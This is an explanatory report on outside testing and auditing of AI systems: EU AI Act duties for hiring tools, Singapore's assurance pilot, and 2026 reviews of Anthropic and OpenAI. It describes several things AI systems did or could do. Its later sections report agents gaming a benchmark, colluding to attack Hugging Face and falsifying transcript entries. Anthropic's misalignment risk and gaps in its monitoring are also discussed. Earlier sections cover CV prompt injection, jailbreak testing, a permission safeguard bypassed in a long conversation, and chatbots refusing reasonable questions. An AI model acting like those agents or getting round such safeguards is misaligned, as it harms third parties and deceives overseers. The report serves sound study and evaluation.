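| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

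According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates do not depend on the standards, so companies should not expect another delay if the standards are late again.

A private employer's tool that is on the EU market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. All copies of the same type and model share this exemption, including copies sold later. A builder could therefore avoid the duties for years by launching before that date and making no significant design changes.

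For a tool that depends on an outside model, that may not be possible. The Omnibus's explanation of the exemption does not say whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, the model's developer could end the exemption for every tool built on the old version by retiring it.

### The evidence for one stage of the tool

Punzi and colleagues divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, into 94 requirements with about five questions each. To show how a builder would use them, they applied one question from each provision to the scoring stage. They also listed extra evidence for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

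| Provision | Question about scoring | Examples of evidence | Extra evidence for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | What are the known risks in normal use? | Bias tests with invented applicants | Results on benchmark datasets |
| Article 10, data | Which CV features does the builder assume predict job performance? | Tests that remove a feature and compare scores; expert opinion | Analysis of how much each feature matters |
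| Annex IV, documentation | How does the tool calculate the score, and can the builder see every step? | The developer's description of the model; reasons for the chosen measures | The scoring algorithms |
| Article 12, records | Which outputs suggest a risk? | Logs and automatic alerts | Regular benchmark tests |
| Article 13, instructions | Do the instructions describe the test data and its limits? | Languages and groups in the test data | A description of how the data were prepared |
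| Article 14, oversight | What helps recruiters interpret a score? | Explanation methods applied to the outputs | Explanation methods applied to the vectors |
| Article 15, accuracy and security | What could go wrong if an outside system fails? | Version control; a fallback; monitoring | Tests for worse results after a model change |

The last column overstates how useful open models are. A builder could run the benchmark tests for Articles 9 and 12, and the checks after a model change for Article 15, by sending inputs to a closed model. Open weights help a builder repeat a test on exactly the same model, but the case for them is stronger under Annex IV and Article 14, where the builder needs to examine the model's internal calculations.

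If the model is closed, part of the Annex IV evidence is the developer's own description of it. A builder that relies on this description passes on a claim it cannot check.

### What the builder cannot find out

Developers must prepare two sets of documentation. The first, set out in Annex XI of the Act, covers the model's specifications, its training process and the reasons for the main design choices, but only the AI Office and national authorities are entitled to it. The set for builders, in Annex XII, describes the model, its development and the sources of its data at a high level. Developers can also protect trade secrets. A regulator could therefore obtain facts about a hiring tool's model that the company responsible for the tool cannot.

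The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a standard form for recording a model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the form gives builders little beyond what Annexes XI and XII of the Act already require. The Code is also voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign can show compliance with the Act in another way.

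The gap is clearest for training data. Article 10 requires examining the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A language model may have learned from its training text to associate certain jobs with men, but the bank has neither that text nor the developer's records of any checks.

Whether the bank must show anything about that text depends on how regulators read Article 10. For a system developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models", the article covers only the test data. Punzi and colleagues apply this exception because the bank trains nothing, so they mark training-data documentation as not applicable. But another company did train the language model, and a regulator could argue that a tool built on it does use such techniques. The bank would then have to provide evidence that it cannot obtain. If Punzi and colleagues are right, the bank can comply without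 anyone assessing the training data for use in hiring.

The bank has three main ways to fill such gaps. It can negotiate a contract with the developer, choose an open-weight model, or run black-box tests. None of them covers every item:

| What the builder needs to know | Contract with the developer | Open weights | Black-box tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How anyone checked the training data for bias | Could provide a summary of the checks, if there were any | Do not include the data | Reveal biased scores but not their source |
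| Why an applicant received a score | Of little help | Allow closer analysis | Show which changes to a CV alter the score |
| Why the developer designed the model as it did | Could provide Annex XI material | Do not record the reasons | Of no help |
| How accurate the tool is for this employer's jobs | Could provide general results and known failures | Make tests easier to repeat | The best source |
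| Whether anyone tampered with the training | Could provide security records | Of limited help, because tampering is hard to spot | Unlikely to find a well-hidden flaw |
| Whether the model will stay the same | Could guarantee notice and access to old versions | Let the builder keep its own copy | Detect a change after it happens |

### Contracts

Article 25(4) requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the builder will receive, and this must be enough for the builder to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, which makes clear that model developers are covered. It also made a breach of this duty punishable by fines. These duties are part of the postponed rules, however, so a bank choosing a model in 2026 cannot yet rely on them.

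The developer will usually have more bargaining power than the builder. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms, but the Office had published none when Punzi and colleagues wrote. As substitutes, they point to a set of clauses for public bodies buying AI, drafted with the Commission's support, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law.

The Omnibus also lists what the original provider must supply when a firm converts a finished system to high-risk use, for example by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. The list includes adequate technical documentation, the system's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by prohibiting such conversions in advance. Article 25(4) contains no such exception for suppliers, but a developer could still refuse to let customers use its model for hiring.

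If the developer never checked how its training text portrays older workers, it has no findings to share, even under a generous contract. A contract could require new tests. It could also let an independent auditor read confidential records and report only a conclusion, which would give the builder some assurance about the records without revealing any trade secrets.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model avoids unannounced updates, because the bank can run its own copy for as long as it likes. Applicants' CVs also stay on computers the bank controls. Engineers can study how parts of a CV affect the model's internal calculations, though the results may still be hard to interpret. Punzi and colleagues consider open models opaque too, and they say companies choose closed models partly because they perform better.

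Article 25(4) still applies to a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the exemption for free and open-source tools and components does not cover general-purpose models. A bank could download such a model without contacting the developer, and it is unclear what form their written agreement would then take. The licence might serve as the agreement, but a standard licence is unlikely to contain everything a hiring tool's builder needs.

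### Black-box tests

Black-box tests provide the most direct evidence of how the tool treats applicants. The builder can prepare pairs of CVs that differ in only one detail, such as a man's or a woman's name, and compare the scores. It can also remove a qualification or an employment gap to see how much the score changes. These tests measure how the tool performs its task in the employer's languages and job types, which the model developer's general tests may not cover.

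They can also expose some attacks, such as white-fonting, in which an applicant hides text in a CV by making it the same colour as the page. A recruiter sees nothing unusual, but the software may read an instruction to rank the applicant first. A builder can test for this by planting such text in its own samples.

Asking the language model to explain its score is less reliable than removing items from the CV to see which ones change the score. The model's explanation may sound plausible without reflecting how it arrived at the number, and Punzi and colleagues ask builders how they deal with that risk.

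Testing for bias by ethnicity or religion raises a data protection problem. The Omnibus widened the right to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, which gives companies that test recruitment tools more flexibility, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The use must still be strictly necessary, and other parties must not receive the data or have access to it. A bank that sent applicants' ethnicity to a model on the developer's servers would probably break that condition.

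The bank could keep the ethnicity records itself and match them to the scores afterwards, although some CVs reveal a person's religion or background anyway. The same condition could prevent an outside auditor from seeing the data. One solution is the arrangement used in Amsterdam, where journalists wrote the tests and city staff ran them on the protected records.

### When the developer updates the model

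If the bank tests its tool in January and the developer replaces the model in March, the January results for accuracy and bias describe a model that the bank no longer uses. Evidence about unchanged parts, such as the logs, the parsing software and the recruiters' training, still holds. The bank can also run the same test CVs through the new version and compare the results.

That comparison needs a large sample. If the new version shortlists 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, the impact ratio is 0.8. To have a four in five chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level, the bank would need about 1,440 CVs each from men and women. Matched pairs of CVs would usually reduce the number, because each pair differs in only one respect. The bank would have to repeat the comparison for every update that might affect the scores.

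Punzi and colleagues ask builders how they track the outside model's version, how they would notice a change that alters results, and whether the logs identify the version behind each score. Without that record, the bank could not tell an applicant or a regulator which model had produced a disputed result.

The law requires a new conformity assessment if one of these changes is a "substantial modification", and the researchers say that switching to a new version of the underlying model might count as one. But the builder can plan for certain changes in its first assessment. For example, the bank could specify that any new version must meet the same limits on accuracy and bias before recruiters use it.

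This works only if the bank has time to test. If the developer replaces a hosted model without notice, the bank must either use an untested version or switch the tool off. Advance notice and continued access to the old version are among the most valuable terms the bank can negotiate. The bank also needs a fallback, such as having recruiters read every CV.

### When the builder fine-tunes the model

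If the bank fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, Article 10 would then clearly cover the training data it adds. The bank might use its past hiring decisions so that the scores match its recruiters' preferences. It would have to examine those decisions for bias, and Amsterdam's welfare records show why that matters. The training-data documentation that Punzi and colleagues marked as not applicable would become compulsory for the bank's own data.

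Fine-tuning also weakens the developer's evidence. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a modification can make a model more capable or damage its safety features, even when nobody intends it. The company making the change may know too little about the original model to notice, and the developer cannot predict every change customers might make.

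The developer's account of where its original training data came from remains true after fine-tuning. The developer's test results, and any the bank obtained before the change, do not automatically apply to the modified model, so the bank would have to check accuracy, bias and resistance to attack again. If the developer later retires the original model, the bank may have to fine-tune the replacement and repeat these checks.

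A company that modifies a model can also take on the developer's duties. Under the Act, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear when this would make the modifier responsible. They reported that the AI Office expected very few companies to be affected. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold: the modifier becomes the provider of the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank that fine-tunes a large language model on its hiring records would use far less.

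If the bank stays below the threshold, it avoids the developer's duties under Article 53 but remains responsible for the hiring tool. Williams and colleagues want developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, and would consider direct duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They are mainly concerned about companies that make a model more dangerous without falling under any such rules. From December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover a new hiring tool no matter how little its builder changed the model.

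## Singapore's outside tests of generative AI applications

In Singapore, outside firms have tested AI applications that people already use, whereas the hiring tool that Punzi and colleagues studied was only a design, so nobody could measure how well it worked. The AI Verify Foundation began this testing in February 2025 with the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 firms that specialise in testing it. The foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

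### The pilot's rules

*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's main report on the pilot, argues that most AI testing concerns the safety of general-purpose models, whereas a hospital or bank needs to know whether its whole application is reliable. The application has to meet the standards of a particular workplace, and connecting a model to existing records and software creates more places where something can go wrong.

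The pilot accepted only applications that were live or about to go live and that used at least one language model or multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application as well as the model. The tests were purely technical, so testers did not check whether companies followed their own procedures for training staff or handling complaints.

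Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in a trial or open only to a limited group, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public.

Participants volunteered, so a company that suspected its application was poor had little reason to join. The deployers and testers also kept the scores confidential. The pilot therefore provides useful evidence about how to test such applications but little about how well they work. Because no outside standard set a pass mark, the tests were evaluations rather than audits in the strict sense.

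### Choosing risks and making test data

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and the tester then examined some of them. Inaccurate or unreliable answers were the most common concern, followed by breaches of existing regulations or internal rules. Harmful content mattered most for applications that served the public. These examples come from the AI Verify Foundation:

| Application | Risk | Measure |
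|---|---|---|
| Tool that screens job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, as in New York |
| Tool that drafts a bank's emails to wealthy clients | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements; similarity between drafts from the same inputs |
| Assistant for money-laundering investigations | Wrong facts in case summaries | Whether key amounts, dates and names are present and correct |
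| Airport chatbot | Refusing reasonable questions | Share of refusals where the chatbot could have answered |

Testers seldom used standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. A benchmark can show whether an application produces abusive text or insecure code, but not whether a chatbot answers correctly from a company's own documents. No public benchmark includes the electricity supplier's payment rules, for example.

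Most testers therefore used data made for the particular application. Some took it from past records, and one had a language model write questions from the documents that a road safety chatbot relied on. Others also simulated unusual requests. The testing firm Resaro introduced missing values and numerical errors into 100 typical queries to the anti-money-laundering assistant. Even so, 13 of the 17 participants called finding suitable test data a major challenge.

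A deployer's local knowledge could make the test data more relevant. Fourtitude, a software firm, had built a customer-service chatbot for companies and public bodies in Malaysia and worried that a model trained overseas might mishandle local racial and religious sensitivities. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025), the firm supplied 68 prompts on sensitive topics. AIDX, a testing company, applied ten attack methods to each, producing 680 hostile prompts.

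AIDX also ran the same tests on the language model by itself. The difference between the two sets of results indicates how much protection Fourtitude's filters and instructions add. The foundation published only a disguised version of the results, in which the application was safer than the model alone.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

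### Language models as judges

Testers then judged whether each answer was acceptable. They used language models in 14 of the 17 cases and human reviewers in 13, and many combined the two. They used fixed rules, such as a program that checks whether a date matches the record, in ten cases and smaller AI models in four.

A language model acting as a judge receives an answer with instructions for scoring it, and often the source documents. It can assess thousands of free-text answers, more than a team of experts would have time to read, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A judge that catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the correct ones will flag 16 wrong answers and 49 correct ones, for a total of 65 reported errors, more than three times the true number.

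Testers can estimate these error rates by having people score a sample of the same answers. The sample needs to include answers that the judge passed, so that people can find the problems it missed. In the Fourtitude tests, experts reviewed only high-risk answers with low scores, so they could not have found an offensive answer that the automated scoring had accepted.

The instructions to the judge also affect the result. A common measure called faithfulness compares an answer with its source documents, but the AI Verify Foundation points out that it can mean either that the documents support the answer or only that they don't contradict it. If the chatbot offers the customer three instalments and the electricity supplier's documents don't mention instalments, the answer fails the first test but passes the second.

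Average scores can also mislead. Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, has a chatbot that answers the public's health questions. AIDX scored its replies to inappropriate requests from 5, for a refusal that steers the user to something safe, down to 1, for full compliance. AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that a score of 4.9 could still conceal critical risks. For example, the average would be 4.9 if 975 replies scored 5 and 25 scored 1.

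### Colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital, has an application that reads patients' colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends when they should have their next check. It uses a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude. The model extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of any polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel), then writes a summary with a recommendation based on American medical guidelines. The hospital hoped to use the application widely without a person verifying every summary.

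Before the pilot, the hospital had scored the summaries with a popular open-source tool. Such a tool may give every claim equal weight, although one wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes more detailed tests designed by the consulting firm SoftServe. The firm used about 100 anonymised past reports, with reference answers prepared by hospital staff and medical experts, and turned the guidelines into a short computer program.

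| Test | What SoftServe planned to compare |
|---|---|
| A | The application's facts with the reference facts |
| B | The application's recommendation with the reference recommendation |
| C | The application's facts with one another; for example, a report with no adenomas, a type of polyp, should give no size for the largest one |
| D | The application's recommendation with the one that the guidelines give for the application's own facts |
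| E | The reference answers with one another |

The tests help locate an error. If the application passes A but fails D, it has read the report correctly but misapplied the guidelines. If it fails A but passes D, it has misread the report and then applied the guidelines correctly to the wrong facts.

The scores are confidential, but the foundation published some of the findings. The most important was that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. Suppose the guidelines call for an early check if a patient has a large polyp or many small ones. An application that miscounts the polyps but records a large one will still recommend an early check. The same miscount could delay the check for a patient who has only small polyps. A tester who looked only at recommendations would have marked the first patient's summary as correct and missed the miscount.

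SoftServe also found that extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. That result is hard to interpret because the case study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference facts, which count as correct by definition. SoftServe did not run test E, so mistakes in the reference answers could also have counted against the application. Its program for the guidelines also missed some unusual cases.

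The sample was too small to justify removing the human check. Even if the application had made no errors on 100 reports, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 3 per cent. SoftServe acknowledged that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports. The tests took only about 30 hours of staff time, but a larger sample would have required more work from the experts who prepare the reference answers.

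### Changi Airport's chatbot

AskMax, a chatbot for travellers at Changi Airport, answers questions on topics such as check-in, shops and transport. It filters each question, searches the airport's documents, has a language model write an answer and checks the answer before sending it. The airport's operator worked with two testing firms, and AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes both sets of tests.

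PRISM Eval, a French firm, tried to make the chatbot produce harmful content. Its software submitted about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate, violence and contraband, and refined them based on the chatbot's replies. A language model scored each reply from −2, for a complete refusal, to 4, for detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

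PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get a harmful reply. A higher number is better, but nobody has established how many steps are enough for a public chatbot. The firm compared AskMax's result with its rankings of language models, although those models lack the airport's filters and documents. The airport had to judge the results mainly against its own expectations.

Guardrails AI, an American firm, simulated ordinary travellers. It generated about 100 conversations on each topic from the airport's documents and ran them on a copy of the chatbot. Three automated judges checked for invented information, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. The judge for invented information split each answer into claims and checked every claim against the documents. The firm adjusted the judges over three or four rounds to match what the airport wanted, and its staff reviewed a sample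 of results from every topic.

This method depends heavily on the documents, because they supplied both the questions and the answer key. If a document gives the wrong terminal for an airline, a chatbot that repeats the mistake will pass. The test is also less likely to include questions that travellers ask but the documents don't cover.

The airport's results are confidential too. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), an airport executive says the simulations uncovered overlooked cases and the firm's report identified areas for improvement. The post, which promotes the firm's product, contains no error rates, so it doesn't show how serious the problems were.

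Guardrails AI tested only the AskMax chatbot's final replies, not its internal steps. If the chatbot sent a traveller to the wrong terminal, the test could flag the answer but not show whether the search had found the wrong document or the model had misread the right one.

### Why testers asked to look inside

Neumann and Singh use the word "cascade" for effects that build up as one component of a system passes its output to another. Different organisations often run the components, and each usually sees only its own. Their workplace chatbot, which turns an employee's remark about stress into a formal report, involves this sequence:

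1. The employee writes that he feels overwhelmed.
2. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
3. An outside AI service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis.
4. The service's result triggers a crisis plan, which goes to the company's server.
5. A language model receives the plan and writes a supportive reply, and the company ends up with a formal report.

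Testing the language model alone would turn up nothing wrong, because a supportive reply is the right response to a crisis. Someone who saw only the reply and the report would know that the system had overreacted but not why. The database might have added irrelevant messages, the outside service might be too sensitive, or the company might be wrong to act on a single automated result. Each cause has a different remedy, and the company could not repair the outside service itself.

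A tester who can see what passes between the components can investigate further, for example by submitting the same remark without the older messages. If the crisis label disappeared, the database would be part of the cause. The tester would also know to try both messages that the service classifies as a crisis and messages that it doesn't, because they follow different routes through the system.

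In the hospital tests, SoftServe found wrong facts behind correct recommendations, which is evidence for Neumann and Singh's argument. Advai, another firm in the pilot, attacked a scam-checking service that worked in several steps. Knowing how each step passed work to the next helped Advai refine its attacks.

The foundation recommends testing intermediate steps, especially in high-stakes uses that justify the extra effort. Many testers could not do so because they had no way to trace what happened inside the applications, and confidentiality sometimes kept them from seeing test data, standing instructions or the application itself. At Changi General Hospital, staff had to change the prompt so that the application would list the eight facts in a suitable format. SoftServe therefore tested a slightly different version from the one doctors would use.

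Testers could look inside an application without being able to look inside its model. The hospital and Fourtitude both used Claude, whose weights are private, so their testers could see only the text it produced. SoftServe could find out that the model had misread a report, but not which part of its training had caused the mistake. The hospital could respond by rewriting the prompt, fine-tuning the model again or choosing another one.

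### The Sandbox and tests of AI agents

The foundation and IMDA followed the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) lists similar terms to the pilot's, but an application must also add something new, such as an industry or a type of risk that the pilot had not covered. Participants may exclude regulators, and the programme does not certify the applications.

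By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total appears to include the 17 from the pilot, since the foundation lists 13 new case studies for 2026.

The Sandbox uses IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models, as its baseline. The 2025 draft covered invented information, undesirable content, disclosure of private data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The final version came out in January 2026 and covers five main risks, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

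Some of the newer tests examined agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. One of these tests covered CityInsights, a chatbot for managers at the property company City Developments. A supervising agent checks which kinds of data a user may see and passes the question to a specialist agent, which retrieves the answer. The testing firm Knovel Engineering tested the chatbot in about 1,000 interactions, using seven accounts with different permissions, and reports its findings in AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*.

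The chatbot generally refused direct requests for restricted data. It also refused an indirect request at the start of a new conversation, but complied with the same request after several legitimate questions. Neither indirect wording nor a long conversation alone was enough to get past the safeguard, so testers who tried them separately would have missed the fault.

Knovel also asked the chatbot for the same figures in different words and got inconsistent answers. For one property, the chatbot gave an average remaining lease of 0.02 years and then 0.0177 years, but this is weak evidence of an error because the two numbers agree after rounding. The chatbot also sometimes answered "unknown" when the database held the figure, which is stronger evidence.

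City Developments fixed both problems, and Knovel confirmed the repairs by testing again. But the new restrictions were so tight that the chatbot began refusing to explain how it reached its answers. A repair can change other behaviour, so a tester needs to repeat the tests that the application has already passed. The work took Knovel about 240 hours and City Developments 50.

Knovel tested Earlybird, an accounting service, for errors that can persist. Earlybird's agents match bank payments with invoices and store confirmed matches in memory so they can handle similar payments later without a new analysis. A wrong match could therefore affect later accounts. Knovel used about 100 documents, blurred or rotated some, and tried to corrupt the memory with manipulated documents.

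According to AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*, the agents worked reliably, and attacks that used a single document did not spread to later work. The case study describes the memory test results only as highlighting the need for safeguards and human oversight. It gives no error rates, so readers have to trust the tester and its client to accept the conclusion that such accounting tools have reached "strong operational maturity".

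### Accrediting the testers

Participants in the pilot asked for common standards and a way to recognise competent testers. Some wanted two firms that tested the same system to reach the same result, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. The foundation announced an accreditation programme in May 2026 and has since approved the first firms.

To be accredited, a firm must show that it can perform the particular tests it offers, measured against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The foundation also examines its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. Vulcan, one of the firms that expressed early interest, told The Straits Times that many testers may only run public benchmarks or generic hostile prompts, and that this is not enough. Vulcan could gain customers from the scheme, but the pilot's experience with benchmarks supports its point.

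The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* do not cover a testing firm's independence from its clients. New York's law has rules on independence but no approved list of auditors. Accreditation applies to the firm, so it does not mean that an application the firm has tested is safe.

The foundation warns buyers that an accredited firm's assessment covers only an agreed set of risks at the time of the test. It does not cover later updates, differences between deployments, or the risks of connecting an application to other companies' systems. Neumann and Singh's workplace chatbot failed at such a connection. The foundation leaves responsibility for those risks with the organisation that buys the test.

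## Outside assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The testers in Singapore examined finished applications, and the organisations using them could explain what each one was for. In 2026 outside researchers also assessed whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models might cause serious harm, including during the companies' own testing and internal use. Most of these researchers came from METR, the nonprofit that relies on AI companies for access to unreleased models.

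### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

A model is misaligned when its behaviour serves aims that its developer did not intend. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low. The argument mainly concerns Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, and a model that Anthropic calls "Model 2". It consists of eight claims, beginning with these five:

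1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about would be expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Anthropic may also have missed severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, but the expected harm from it is low.
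5. If known or situational misalignment did push a model towards a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.

As evidence that it has not missed misalignment throughout a model, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models and with training designed to produce misbehaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. It is less sure of its safeguards here, and thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

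Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as it builds larger models. The chapter includes Claude's review of the argument, which is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

### METR's qualified agreement

On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". In some respects, METR (2026) had more information for its March review of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it received private passages from Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

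Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. A conclusion that depends on limited ability covers only the models assessed and will need revisiting with each stronger one. The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

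They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is compatible with their agreement that the risk was low, because a misaligned model may still be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report also led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than that report suggested. If they were right, the redactions made the monitoring look better than it was.

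Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology in response to the company's comments. But a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers cannot know whether a company has blocked others. Auditors in New York had a similar problem with clients who paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it. By ISO/IEC's test of independence, which is freedom from the control of the party examined, METR formed its judgement independently, but Anthropic could still have blocked publication.

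### What there was to measure

Researchers at Michigan could check sepsis alerts against hospital records. METR had no comparable records, because no model had caused a catastrophe of the kind in question. The people at risk were the general public, so METR had no group of patients or claimants to sample. It often had no separate deployer to consult either, because much of Anthropic's argument concerns models that its own staff use.

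Tests can still provide some evidence, but they can't rule out rare events. Suppose testers put a model in 10,000 risky situations and it behaves well in all of them. The true rate of bad behaviour is then probably below about 3 in 10,000. If staff use the model a million times in similar situations, up to about 300 bad actions would still be consistent with the test results. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

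Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "auditing" companies' claims. She writes that companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Her objection has force, since an audit in the strict sense needs precise criteria, and METR was judging an argument that Anthropic had supplied along with the evidence.

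In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the chapter on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive internal data for this review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. An outsider can dispute a threshold more precisely than a general judgement of low risk, but Anthropic sets this threshold itself and had revised it since its previous risk report.

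Some of these difficulties arise at every large developer. METR had already run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

### An outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a benchmark of hacking exercises when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could therefore examine an actual event, with a victim and records.

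Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their findings and the terms on which they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the three found gaps in the data.

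The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. New laws on AI audits also raise the question of who should pay evaluators. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

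The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance. The investigators called their answers preliminary:

| Question | What the investigators concluded |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public |
| What were their instructions? | To solve hacking exercises using only one specified weakness in each target |
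| What did they do, and when? | They began sharing ways to cheat on 8 July, attacked Hugging Face from 11 July, and largely stopped after many runs ended on 12 July |
| What reasoning did they record? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in to help other agents and to learn how the scoring worked |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes; about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries |
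| Did they work together? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes; by its creators' estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark, and the answer was that the test itself was one cause of the behaviour. The agreement excluded another possible cause, how training had produced agents that would act this way. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. Events before 26 June or after 13 July were also out of scope, although OpenAI has said that agents compromised its own systems after that period. The investigation is therefore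 good evidence of what these agents did in one week, but almost no evidence of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### How far the evidence could be trusted

The investigators depended on OpenAI to select the records. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could learn little from them about agents that stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the earlier ones, from agents that had used the main shared message board.

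Wijk and colleagues tested whether this larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, but that the set captured only a little over 90 per cent of it because parts of many transcripts were missing. An auditor who cannot search a company's systems can use this kind of check to find out whether the company has left much out.

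Reading the records was harder because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had made a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but doubted they would have caught any. Using a different developer's model might have reduced this risk, but the investigators needed a model that OpenAI would allow to read the records.

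OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators' private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where they said otherwise, no further redactions were important to their conclusions.

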